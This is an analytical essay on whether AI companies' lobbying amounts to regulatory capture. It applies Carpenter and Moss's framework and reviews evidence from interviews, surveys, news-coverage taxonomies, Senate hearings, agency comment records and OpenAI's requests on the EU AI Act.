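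Suppose an AI safety law would, without lobbying, bring the public a net benefit of $100 million a year. If lobbying reduces the benefit to $60 million, that is weak capture. If lobbying adds a licensing scheme that keeps out competitors and turns the benefit into a net loss of $20 million, that is strong capture. Lobbying that raised the benefit to $130 million would help the public. In the case of weak capture, the company could truthfully say that the law it shaped is better than no law, even though its lobbying cost the public $40 million a year.

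The distinction depends on results, not motives. If officials wrote a rule entirely to please an industry and the public still gained from it, Carpenter and Moss would classify the capture as weak. They use the distinction mainly against followers of Stigler who treat any sign of capture as a reason to deregulate, arguing that weak capture is a reason to repair a rule instead.

Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when companies make a regulation cheaper to comply with, less strict or less well enforced than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking regulators issued rulings that overrode state mortgage laws for national banks and federal savings institutions. Where corrosive capture is strong, repealing the regulation would remove what little protection remains, so the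 remedy is a new regulatory framework.

Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to be capture when elected legislators carry it out than when an agency does so on its own. It would therefore take more evidence to show capture in a preemption law that Congress debated and passed than in an agency's quiet decision not to enforce a rule.

### What a defender would have to show

A company that claims its influence made people safer should likewise state a model of the public interest that others can contest, show that policy moved closer to it, and show that its own actions caused an appreciable part of that movement. It does not have to prove good intentions. If a lab backed whistleblower protections only to embarrass a rival, the protections would still help whistleblowers.

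Both defenders and critics of a company's lobbying tend to leave out causation. They argue that a law is good or bad and that the company supported it, but not that the company's support changed anything. If neither side can show what the company changed, neither has made its case, and nobody knows who is right. One reason to be harder on the defender is that the company has its own drafts, emails and meeting notes, which an outside critic usually doesn't have. A company that claims credit for a provision but won't release the records that could confirm it gives the public little reason to believe the claim.

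### Choosing a benchmark

Carpenter and Moss don't say what the public interest is. They mention two common measures, the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, and leave the choice to whoever makes the claim. For AI there are at least four candidates:

- Harm prevented is the reduction in deaths, injuries or the chance of a catastrophe, whatever the reduction costs.
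- Net welfare also subtracts the costs, including the benefits people lose when a useful product arrives late.
- Informed public opinion is what citizens would support after hearing the evidence and arguments from several sides. Ordinary polls are only a rough substitute.
- Expert agreement is what most qualified people without a stake in the outcome would recommend. Many AI specialists do have a stake because they work for labs, and experts have named 14 different goals that regulation might serve.

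SB 53 shows how these benchmarks can conflict. The law requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report certain safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers inside labs, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a survey of the labs' positions, describes both SB 53 and the RAISE Act as too weak to make more than a trivial difference, but reports that trusted experts were more optimistic. SB 53 might therefore fail a benchmark that requires a large reduction in harm but pass one based on expert agreement.

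A transparency law might also pass a net welfare test, because publishing documents costs little. Suppose an AI accident that would do $100 billion of damage has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a transparency law that costs $20 million a year lowers the chance to 1.9%. The expected saving is 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million a year, so the law has a net benefit of $80 million a year even though 95% of the risk remains.

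A stricter law that cut the chance to 1% would do far better on harm prevented. But if it cost $1.5 billion a year, it would fail on net welfare, because the expected saving would be only $1 billion. If the accident would do $200 billion of damage, the saving would double and the stricter law would pass on both counts. Two people can therefore accept the same benchmark, agree on every fact about a company's lobbying, and still disagree about whether the lobbying hurt the public, because no such accident has ever happened and they estimate its damage differently.

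People should state their benchmark before they look at a company's record, though the choice of benchmark need not be arbitrary. Otherwise critics and the company can each pick the standard that supports their case. A law's stated purpose can also serve as a benchmark for the agency that later enforces it, but not for the law itself.

### Finding the counterfactual

The second and third parts of the test depend on what would have happened without the companies' influence. Nobody can observe that directly, and counting the companies' wins and losses is a poor substitute.

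Suppose legislators choose how strict a safety law should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and a company wants a 3. In one state, legislators had already settled on a 3 for budget reasons, so the company's lobbying for a 3 changes nothing. In another state, the sponsor had planned to propose an 8, but the company persuades the sponsor in private meetings to introduce a 5. The company publicly opposes the 5, and the legislature passes it anyway. A tally of wins and losses would count the first state as a win and the second as a loss, even though the company had no effect in the first and lowered the law by three points in the second.

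A company may get the policy it wanted without having influenced the outcome. Officials may already agree with it, its lobbyists may choose requests they expect to succeed, or other companies may be asking for the same thing. If two labs oppose a bill and either one's opposition would have been enough to kill it, neither lab changed the outcome on its own, but the two together did. A critic of the industry therefore has to show that the outcome would have been different if no lab had lobbied, while a critic of one lab has to show that it would have been different if only that lab had not.

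SB 1047 is an example of the difficulty. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all opposed the bill, which the governor vetoed. The veto was the outcome they wanted, but that alone doesn't show that any of them caused it. Anthropic helped shape the bill's final text, but the bill never took effect.

Influence is hardest to see when it comes before a bill. An essay in ProMarket suggests that, besides the familiar routes of money and control over information, influence can come through governments choosing a disproportionate number of biased experts to design rules. If every member of an advisory committee considers licensing unrealistic, legislators may never propose it, and the companies may then lose a public fight over a much milder reporting rule.

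Governments and labs have also influenced each other for so long that it is hard to say who led. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the growing agreement on published safety frameworks to a "complex coevolution between governments and companies." Some labs wrote voluntary frameworks before any law required them, and governments then obtained pledges from more companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Several US states have since passed or proposed laws with similar requirements. A lab could say that it invented the policy, that it gave in to pressure, or both.

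Researchers can still narrow the uncertainty by comparing dated drafts from before and after a company's comments, checking what officials had said earlier, and looking for similar jurisdictions where the company did not lobby. This method, called process tracing, reconstructs a decision step by step to see which request changed which provision. It works better for a single clause than for a whole law, because fewer people and events could have caused the change.

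### Does a good law excuse unequal influence?

Even a complete answer about safety would leave an objection that doesn't depend on results. Some political philosophers hold that citizens are entitled to an equal say, whatever the laws turn out to be. Thomas Christiano has argued that justice requires citizens to have equal resources for influencing decisions about their society. Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, denies that the case for democracy is that it gives people what they want, and bases it on social equality, in which nobody stands above anyone else. Applied to AI companies, the argument runs as follows:

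1. All citizens have an equal claim to opportunities to influence the laws that govern them.
2. Some AI companies use wealth and private access to gain far more opportunity than ordinary citizens have.
3. A good law does not satisfy the claim in premise 1, because the claim concerns people's standing in the decision and not what they receive from it.
4. Therefore, such influence wrongs citizens even when the resulting law makes them safer.

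Some evidence supports the second premise. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI issues, and that the vast majority of AI lobbyists represented corporate interests. The count includes work on data centers and self-driving vehicles. These figures are clearer evidence of unequal lobbying effort than of unequal influence on policy, but unequal effort is relevant because the argument is about opportunity.

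The third premise is the most controversial. In its favor, most people would object if a wise and generous billionaire chose their town's laws, even if every law was good. Many philosophers also want a defense of political equality that doesn't depend on results because, as *Power, not Wisdom* reports, they worry that voters are often ignorant or short-sighted.

The opposing view is that results matter more than equal influence. Estlund (2000) argues that concern for the quality of decisions is a reason to reject substantive equality of influence as a goal. In AI policy, excluding the labs' experts could lead to deaths. Suppose a legislature plans to require an emergency shutdown test, and only a lab's engineers know that the test would also disable software in hospitals. If legislators refuse to meet the lab for the sake of a fair procedure, patients may die, and those patients are among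 the citizens whose equal standing the procedure was meant to respect.

This reply shows that officials need the engineers' knowledge, but not that the lab needs private access or political money. Legislators could call the engineers to a public hearing and pay independent specialists to check their testimony. Wider participation can also improve the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument that democracy tends to produce better-informed decisions because it can use many sources of information and criticism. Hospital staff, for example, might have noticed the problem without the lab.

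The reply is stronger when the information can't be made public, as with a security flaw that criminals could exploit. Officials may then need a closed meeting, although they could keep a record of it and invite an independent expert. Limits on company spending raise another difficulty because political equality can conflict with free expression, as Christiano discusses in *Money in Politics* (2012).

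A good result can be reason enough to keep a law, but it is a poor defense of the process that produced it if a fairer process would have supplied the same information.

### Judging accountability

Philosophers may never agree on how equal influence should be, but an observer can check whether citizens had a realistic chance to see, contest and reverse a decision. Four questions cover most of this:

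- Disclosure: could an opponent find out, before the vote, which company had asked for which provision?
- Comparable access: did opponents get similar meetings, time to respond and technical information? One public comment period is not equivalent to months of private drafting.
- Public reasons: did officials explain the decision in terms that outsiders could check, and did they answer the main objections?
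- Reversibility: could a later legislature change the rule through ordinary procedures, and could it do so before the harm became permanent?

A decision can do well on some of these and badly on others. A federal preemption law might pass after open hearings, and a later Congress could repeal it. But if it barred states from trying stricter rules in the meantime, voters would have less evidence about whether to ask for repeal.

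Safety and accountability vary independently. In each hypothetical case below, the company's effort made the difference.

| | Accountable | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Safer** | A lab testifies in public that a standard test misses dangerous abilities. Its critics respond, and legislators require a better test. | A lab privately gives an official the text of a useful incident-reporting rule. The public learns who wrote it a year after the vote. |
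| **Less safe** | Labs argue at open hearings for shorter testing. Consumer groups get equal time, but legislators side with the labs and explain why. A model that longer testing would have stopped later causes injuries. | A lobbyist has a clause that keeps accident reports secret added to a long budget bill on the night before the vote. |

The reporting rule is useful but was made in secret, so there is reason to keep it and change how officials deal with companies. The decision on testing was made openly but is mistaken, so a different rule is needed, and citizens already have the means to ask for one.

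### Scoring companies against a fixed standard

Climate policy has a working example of how to measure corporate influence systematically. The nonprofit think tank InfluenceMap runs a database, LobbyMap, that covered about 600 companies and 300 industry groups in September 2024. According to its *LobbyMap Methodology*, researchers collect public evidence such as comments to regulators, executives' statements, financial filings and documents obtained through freedom of information requests. They compare each item with a benchmark and score it from +2 for strong support to −2 for opposition. A carmaker that endorsed an emissions standard in principle but asked for major exceptions would score −1.

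InfluenceMap uses two kinds of benchmark. For general questions, such as how long countries should rely on natural gas, it uses the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. For specific proposals, it normally uses the text from the government body responsible for cutting emissions. It does not use a government proposal that industry has already significantly influenced, or one that clearly conflicts with the IPCC's guidance. Otherwise a company could weaken a proposal in private and then earn a high score for supporting it.

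InfluenceMap combines the items into a score from 0 to 100. It gives more weight to recent evidence, comments to regulators, and positions on specific policies, so a company can't earn a high score just by praising the Paris Agreement. InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions* explains that a score above 75 indicates broad support for policy in line with climate science, while scores below 50 indicate growing misalignment. A second score covers the company's trade associations, with more weight for those in which it plays a leading role. A third measures how active the company is, regardless of its position.

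InfluenceMap's method doesn't measure a company's impact on a particular decision, which InfluenceMap lists as a subject for further research. Under Carpenter's test, the scores provide a benchmark and evidence that a company acted, but they don't show that policy shifted or why. They also exclude private meetings that leave no public trace.

The closest equivalent for AI is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Only one covers engagement with safety regulation. It belongs to a group of ten indicators on information sharing, for which Anthropic received a B+ and OpenAI a B−. Reviewers from a panel of seven experts gave one grade for the whole group and decided how much each indicator should count, so these are not grades for lobbying. The index is also less neutral than a measure based on the IPCC, because one of the ten indicators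 is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable.

Parts of InfluenceMap's method would transfer easily to AI labs. Researchers could archive and date each lab's statements, separate specific requests from general support for regulation, and score trade associations. The associations matter because some labs have left it to them to oppose bills. For instance, the Future of Life Institute recorded no public position from Meta on SB 53, but found that Meta had opposed the RAISE Act through several affiliated groups.

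The benchmark is much harder to transfer to AI. Governments agreed in Paris on a temperature goal, and the IPCC can assess which policies are compatible with it. Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI risk. Their proposals are a weaker substitute in AI policy than in climate policy because labs helped develop many of the ideas in them. A proposal that industry had significantly influenced would not qualify as a benchmark under InfluenceMap's own rule.

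Anthropic's score on preemption would depend on the benchmark used. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it stated a preference for federal rules. The Future of Life Institute treats that preference as a departure from the company's earlier opposition to preemption. A benchmark based on state authority would lower Anthropic's score for the statement, but one based on a strong national standard might not.

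An essay in ProMarket favors a widely accepted index of capture, but concedes that researchers lack the metrics and enough qualified, unbiased auditors to apply them. Until they have these, an AI index could score each lab against several published benchmarks and show the results side by side. Readers could then see which labs rank high or low on all of them and which labs' ranks depend on the benchmark.

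## What experts and news coverage report

Much of the contact between companies and officials is private, and neither side has a strong reason to disclose it. Researchers have therefore interviewed people who work close to AI policy, surveyed larger groups of experts, and analyzed news reports and hearing transcripts. These methods are good at identifying the tactics companies use and the arguments they make. They can't establish what a government would have decided without those tactics, or whether its decision harmed the public, so they provide only part of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires.

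### Interviews from early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from civil society groups, four of them in Europe. The team did not contact anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models.

The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, which means steering officials toward some problems and solutions and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control over information in 9.

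The experts said companies set the agenda partly by telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China. They said companies also draw attention to chatbots and image generators, which leaves police and military uses of the same models out of the discussion. The former congressional staffer added that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have far more data than Congress does, and compared debating them on these details to disputing the military's statistics with the military.

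On advocacy, an expert at a technical research organization thought the appearance of an industry consensus was the most powerful channel, because governments often defer to it. Trade associations can create that appearance. The current congressional staffer said they generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, even though some of their members may want it. Another interviewee recalled that Microsoft had hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and later became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The story is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show that Microsoft changed a bill.

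Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas public debate had focused on large companies using strict rules to shut out competitors. Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One reasoned that AI developers had little to protect because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The first reason has become much weaker as the labs have gained paying customers. The interviews are evidence against David Sacks's theory of regulatory capture as a description of early 2024, but they provide little evidence about Anthropic's conduct in 2025, when he made the accusation.

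Most interviewees also did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI already reflected capture, although many worried about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring AI policy captured while the debates continue. At the time there was not much to capture, since neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. But a lack of rules was one of the outcomes the experts feared. An interviewee who saw no capture might have thought that the country didn't need rules yet, that companies were not the reason it had none, or that it was too early to say. Only the second of these opinions means that companies had not blocked regulation.

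The researchers found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals rather than random sampling, and deliberately invited people with different political views. They defend the small sample by arguing that few people worked on AI policy and that further interviews often add little in studies of this size. This is a good reason to trust the list of tactics, because an eighteenth expert would probably have named few new ones. But it gives less support to claims about what most experts believe, since inviting a few different people could have changed the majority.

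Wei and colleagues excluded employees of model developers, who would have had an obvious reason to play down their employers' influence. But those employees also know what the companies intended and which requests officials refused. The researchers chose to look only for harm, and not for ways in which industry influence might benefit the public on balance, so their results can't support a conclusion that the influence does more harm than good.

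### Later surveys of experts

The interviews are already out of date on donations and gifts. In early 2024, only four experts considered these an important channel of influence, and a fifth expected them to become one. The super PACs of 2026 have shown that the fifth expert was right.

Later surveys suggest that the fear of weak regulation is widespread. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed AI experts and US adults, and about six in ten people in each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among the experts, 53% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it well. Pew surveyed far more people than the 17 interviewed, but people may expect weak regulation for reasons other than lobbying, such as legislators being slow, divided or short of technical staff.

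Two surveys from 2026 deal with capture more directly. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report the views of foreign policy experts polled by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Regulatory capture was among the experts' top concerns. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and almost 70% thought the leading labs would be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. These answers are forecasts, because the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how AI would reshape the international order by that year.

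*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) presents the other survey, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran with the Future of Life Institute. Its 111 respondents had national security experience and included former senior officials and retired military officers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they worried that the US government depends so heavily on the AI industry's expertise that it is vulnerable to capture. A main finding was that the government cannot verify what the labs tell it.

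The surveys reached different kinds of people and asked about the future or about vulnerability, while Wei and colleagues' interviewees judged policy at the time, so these results don't show that experts have changed their minds since 2024. Someone could consistently believe that dependence on the labs makes capture likely and that capture has not happened yet. The national security survey does support one finding from the interviews, where more than half of the interviewees named companies' control over information as an important channel of influence.

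### Counting tactics in news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, set out to classify the tactics that companies use and count them in news coverage. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss articles about AI regulation. They combined their notes with research on capture by other industries, including tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, and revised the resulting list as they tried it out on articles. The final taxonomy has 27 mechanisms in five categories:

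- Direct influence on policy includes lobbying, private meetings and political contributions.
- Conflicting involvement includes officials who move between government and industry or own part of a company they oversee.
- Market influence includes setting technical standards in groups that leave out other interested parties.
- Elusion of law includes disregarding existing laws or deliberately misreading them.
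- Epistemic and discourse influence includes exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its risks and funding research.

The researchers applied the taxonomy to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool of 100 that team members had collected. For the other 75, they searched Google News for coverage around four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the global AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. The search returned 24,629 results from late 2023 to early 2025. They kept only articles from Reuters, because an analysis of news sites had rated it the most reliable, and sampled 75 of the 181 whose titles seemed relevant.

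The researchers found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, 79 in the first set and 170 in the Reuters set. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common category was epistemic and discourse influence, followed by elusion of law. In 49 articles, they also found an argument justifying the tactics. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about "red tape" (15), and then appeals to national interest and to competitiveness.

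The choice of articles strongly affected the results. The team deliberately collected articles about regulation and capture, and 40% of those sampled mentioned lobbying, compared with 3% of the Reuters set. Neither figure is an estimate of how much lobbying takes place. Experts mentioned advocacy in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, where they could describe events that never reached the news. Journalists at a summit mostly hear what companies say in public, which may partly explain why public argument was the most common category. The team acknowledges that its choice of articles and Reuters' reporting habits may have influenced the findings.

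Classifying the articles also required a lot of interpretation. Two researchers read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and left out any label they could not agree on. This accepted procedure probably removed many simple mistakes, but with so little agreement at the start, another team using the same taxonomy might have reached a noticeably different total.

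### Can a tactic count as capture before its result is known?

A more basic problem is that the researchers labeled an act as a capture mechanism without knowing what came of it. Their definition of lobbying covers any communication meant to influence officials' decisions, whatever its content. An article about a lab warning a regulator that a safety test missed a dangerous ability could add one instance to the total, and so could an article about a lab asking the regulator to abolish the test. The total would be the same whether officials acted on both or neither.

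Some of the other definitions require the reader to make a judgment. A statement counts as "ethics washing" only if the company has taken no meaningful action to support its claims, or is undermining the principles it professes. Finding a "conflation of public and private interest" requires deciding that the public gets no corresponding benefit. A short news report written while a law is still being negotiated will rarely contain enough evidence for either judgment.

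Elusion of law raises a different difficulty, because a company that violates copyright law has not thereby changed the law or influenced the people who write it. Birhane and colleagues answer that repeated violations and weak enforcement could make it normal for AI companies to operate outside the law. That could happen, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees made a similar point about racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook, which the authorities had allowed for years. But the interviewee attributed this to enforcers who didn't understand the technology and lacked the capacity to act. Calling it capture would also require evidence that the company had influenced the enforcers.

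The authors have a reasonable reply to much of this criticism. They describe the 27 items as mechanisms that *enable* capture, say that their results do not address effects on regulation, and offer them as a source of hypotheses. On this reading, the taxonomy is useful even if companies sometimes use the same tactics for good ends, and the total of 249 counts instances of these mechanisms rather than cases in which capture occurred.

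They do not always keep to this reading. They state that the study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs," but their conclusion presents the findings as showing the breadth and depth of capture, and urges policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. Trinity College Dublin's announcement, *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026), also goes further than the data. Zeerak Talat, a co-author, was more careful in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of 'Big Tobacco and Big Pharma'* (2026), saying that the team could not draw a causal link between attempted capture and citizens' loss of power, although the former "seems to hint at the latter."

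The count alone gives little support to the call for an emergency response, since it could have been just as high if every attempt at influence had failed. A better argument for urgency is precautionary. If companies did succeed in weakening regulators, the public would lose the institutions best placed to notice and correct the damage, so waiting for proof could be harmful. The authors also cite evidence from outside their sample, including reports that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI weakened its human rights protections until they were optional. That would be a real change in policy, though someone would still have to show that companies caused it.

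A precautionary argument is most convincing for measures that would do little harm if the fear turned out to be exaggerated. Several of the paper's proposals are of this kind, such as declarations of conflicts of interest and more transparency about how officials make rules. Excluding companies from consultations would require stronger evidence.

### What senators and witnesses took for granted

Hearings offer a more direct view of companies and lawmakers together. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three assumptions that company witnesses and senators shared:

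- AI will bring enormous benefits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of tools that might one day help to cure cancer, while acknowledging that current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.
- AI's development is inevitable. Blumenthal said that he did not expect a pause in development to happen, although some experts had called for one.
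- American AI should embody American values and stay ahead of China's. Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy, in contrast to the Chinese system.

Leach argues that these beliefs made present harms seem worth accepting and strict regulation seem unrealistic or un-American. This resembles the agenda-setting that experts in Wei and colleagues' study described. Transcripts are better evidence of agenda-setting than recollections because anyone can check the transcripts.

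The evidence that industry was the source of these beliefs is weaker. Leach writes that witnesses made up ten of sixteen participants and overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. But the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses and classifies only eight purely as industry. Five more had current or former ties to the industry, among them William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and appeared at a hearing on insiders' perspectives. The others came mainly from universities and the news media. Only two, Altman and Dario Amodei, ran AI labs.

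Senator Cory Booker described AI as a genie out of the bottle at the first hearing, and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said the "genie is already out of the bottle" at the third. Leach quotes Dally first, but Booker could not have taken the metaphor from Dally's testimony. He may have picked up the idea from the industry elsewhere, or both men may have used a common phrase. Some people outside the companies also expected huge benefits from AI. The highest estimate Leach quotes, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a computer science professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

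Sharing an assumption also doesn't commit a senator to weak rules. When Blumenthal dismissed the idea of a pause, he compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which sounds more like a complaint about missing regulation than a defense of leaving companies alone. A company's testimony is also a poor guide to what it will do later. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) contrasts Altman's earlier visit to Washington, when he favored broad AI regulation, with the industry's more recent lobbying.

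Leach's explanation would be more convincing if senators started expressing these assumptions only after contact with companies, and if the senators who adopted them then supported weaker bills than similar colleagues did. Researchers could use process tracing to check both conditions.

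## Comparing companies' written submissions with official texts

Companies' written submissions are easier to check than their conversations with officials. They are dated, and many specify the clause the company wants changed, so anyone who obtains them can compare them with what the government later published. Researchers have analyzed thousands of comments to American agencies, and campaign groups have compared lobbying papers with the EU's rules on AI.

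### The evidence in comments to American agencies

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must normally publish the text, accept written comments from anyone and consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also invite comments when they are only gathering information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 proposals and information requests about AI from ten agencies. Each had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

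The researchers started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664. Most of those they dropped were shorter than two pages, and individuals had written about 80% of the short ones. They also dropped near-identical letters from organized campaigns. In one campaign, an animator and a small-business owner sent almost the same letter, objecting that AI companies had trained on their work without consent or payment. The remaining comments therefore represent the views of organizations better than those of the general public.

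A language model then extracted the citations. When the researchers compared its output with 101 comments they had annotated by hand, about 80% of its extractions were correct, and it had found between 81% and 90% of the citations. This is accurate enough to compare groups of commenters, as long as the model was about equally accurate for each group.

A business comment of average length contained about four citations, while a university comment of the same length contained nearly ten. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited 2.2 to 2.4 times as many. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses.

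These results weaken the theory that AI businesses use public comments for "information capture," the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term for companies gaining control over a decision through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. If they were doing this, their comments should be full of studies and data, but they cite less than every other kind of organization. That may reduce their influence, because former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told another research team that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

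The comparison does not rule out other forms of the theory, however. Wagner is concerned with volume, but the comparison holds length constant. Businesses filed 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. Citations are also a poor measure of technical information. A lab that describes unpublished tests of its own model may cite nothing, yet it gives the agency information that nobody outside the lab can check. Trade associations often represent the same businesses, so a company can send a short, confident letter and leave the documented legal argument to its association. The data also exclude private meetings and lobbying of Congress.

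Businesses weren't unusual in citing their own work, either. More than half of all commenters did so at least once, and 38 organizations made 55% of the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. But the researchers had better information about who wrote research articles than about who wrote web pages, and businesses mostly cited web pages, so the count could have missed many cases of companies citing their own blogs.

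When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review. The figure was 48.6% for civil society groups and 38.5% for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study. Preprints are also common in AI research, and they made up 41.9% of all the research that commenters cited. Universities' own research made up 40.3% of the research works they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses, so the data do not support the statement in the paper's discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often.

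The "honest brokers" of the title are commenters who widen the range of policies that officials consider, while "issue advocates" narrow it. Tran and colleagues put civil society groups in the first category and businesses in the second. This seems too generous to civil society groups, since a campaign group can cite fifty sources that all support the policy it already wanted. The data don't record which policies a comment favored.

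### Whether comments change American rules

Many of the 40 AI requests never led to a binding rule, so Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether the comments had any effect. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined over 30 rules on other subjects and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and other commenters did not. Businesses' influence grew as their share of the comments increased. Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias.

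Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, suggests that agencies often acknowledge comments without acting on them. As Tran and colleagues summarize it, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this because they want a record they can defend in court.

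The law gives agencies a reason to respond to comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that about a decade ago the Supreme Court began to describe responding to comments as a procedural duty in its own right. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes organized interests filing enormous comments that seem designed to prepare for later lawsuits. An agency that answers such a comment at length may be protecting itself against a lawsuit from the company that wrote it.

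Love's result doesn't contradict Yackee and Yackee's, because businesses could lose most of their requests and still win more than anyone else. An unchanged rule also doesn't always mean that a comment failed. A company that likes the proposed text will ask the agency to keep it, and if officials do so despite pressure from others, the comment may have worked.

Shapiro found in *When Will They Listen?* that on rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They agreed to more than half of the requests to clarify language, but to significantly fewer requests to change the policy. A count of successful comments could therefore include many that only clarified the wording.

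Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tried to solve this problem by tracking single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, through EPA rulemakings. They used AI to match comments to 12,243 proposed obligations. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. But when obligations were compared within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most revisions affected obligations that no commenter had mentioned, so an agency evidently makes many changes for its own reasons or because of people who reached it outside the comment process.

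Fan and Yao also found a weakness in the software that compared the old and new texts. When they read a set of revised obligations without seeing the software's labels, they found that similarity of wording did not reliably separate editorial changes from substantive ones. Changing a deadline from 30 days to 300 alters the duty by adding one digit, while an agency can rewrite a whole paragraph without changing the duty. Anyone comparing a company's request with a law therefore has to consider what each text would require.

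Public comments are also only one stage of rulemaking. Holm and Goodwin cite research showing that organized groups have extensive influence before an agency publishes its proposal. Others lobby at the end, when a White House office reviews the agency's rule. Political scientists who studied that review reported in a 2015 LSE blog post that business lobbying during it was associated with larger changes to final rules. Ordinary people mostly take part through mass letter campaigns. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, found that the EPA acknowledged these campaigns but did not change its rules to match them.

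### OpenAI's requests on the EU AI Act

The best-documented European case began in June 2022, when three OpenAI employees met officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which had proposed the AI Act. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, OpenAI was concerned that the law would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk," a label that brings strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper. TIME magazine obtained the paper and the meeting record through freedom of information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) compares the company's requests with the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

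OpenAI had asked legislators to remove an amendment that classed a system as high risk if its text or images could falsely appear to be human work. Parliament's version did not include the amendment. It also dropped earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high risk, and instead created a separate category for "foundation models" with fewer duties, which OpenAI told TIME it had supported. The company had also argued that drafting a job description, or exam questions for a person to review, should not count as high risk. Parliament's version exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI."

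This is stronger evidence than a general complaint about lobbying, because OpenAI made specific requests and the text later moved toward them. But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for the same basic approach, in which the strictest duties fall on whoever uses a model for a risky purpose, so Parliament might have made the same changes even if OpenAI had never written to anyone. OpenAI says policymakers had asked for its views.

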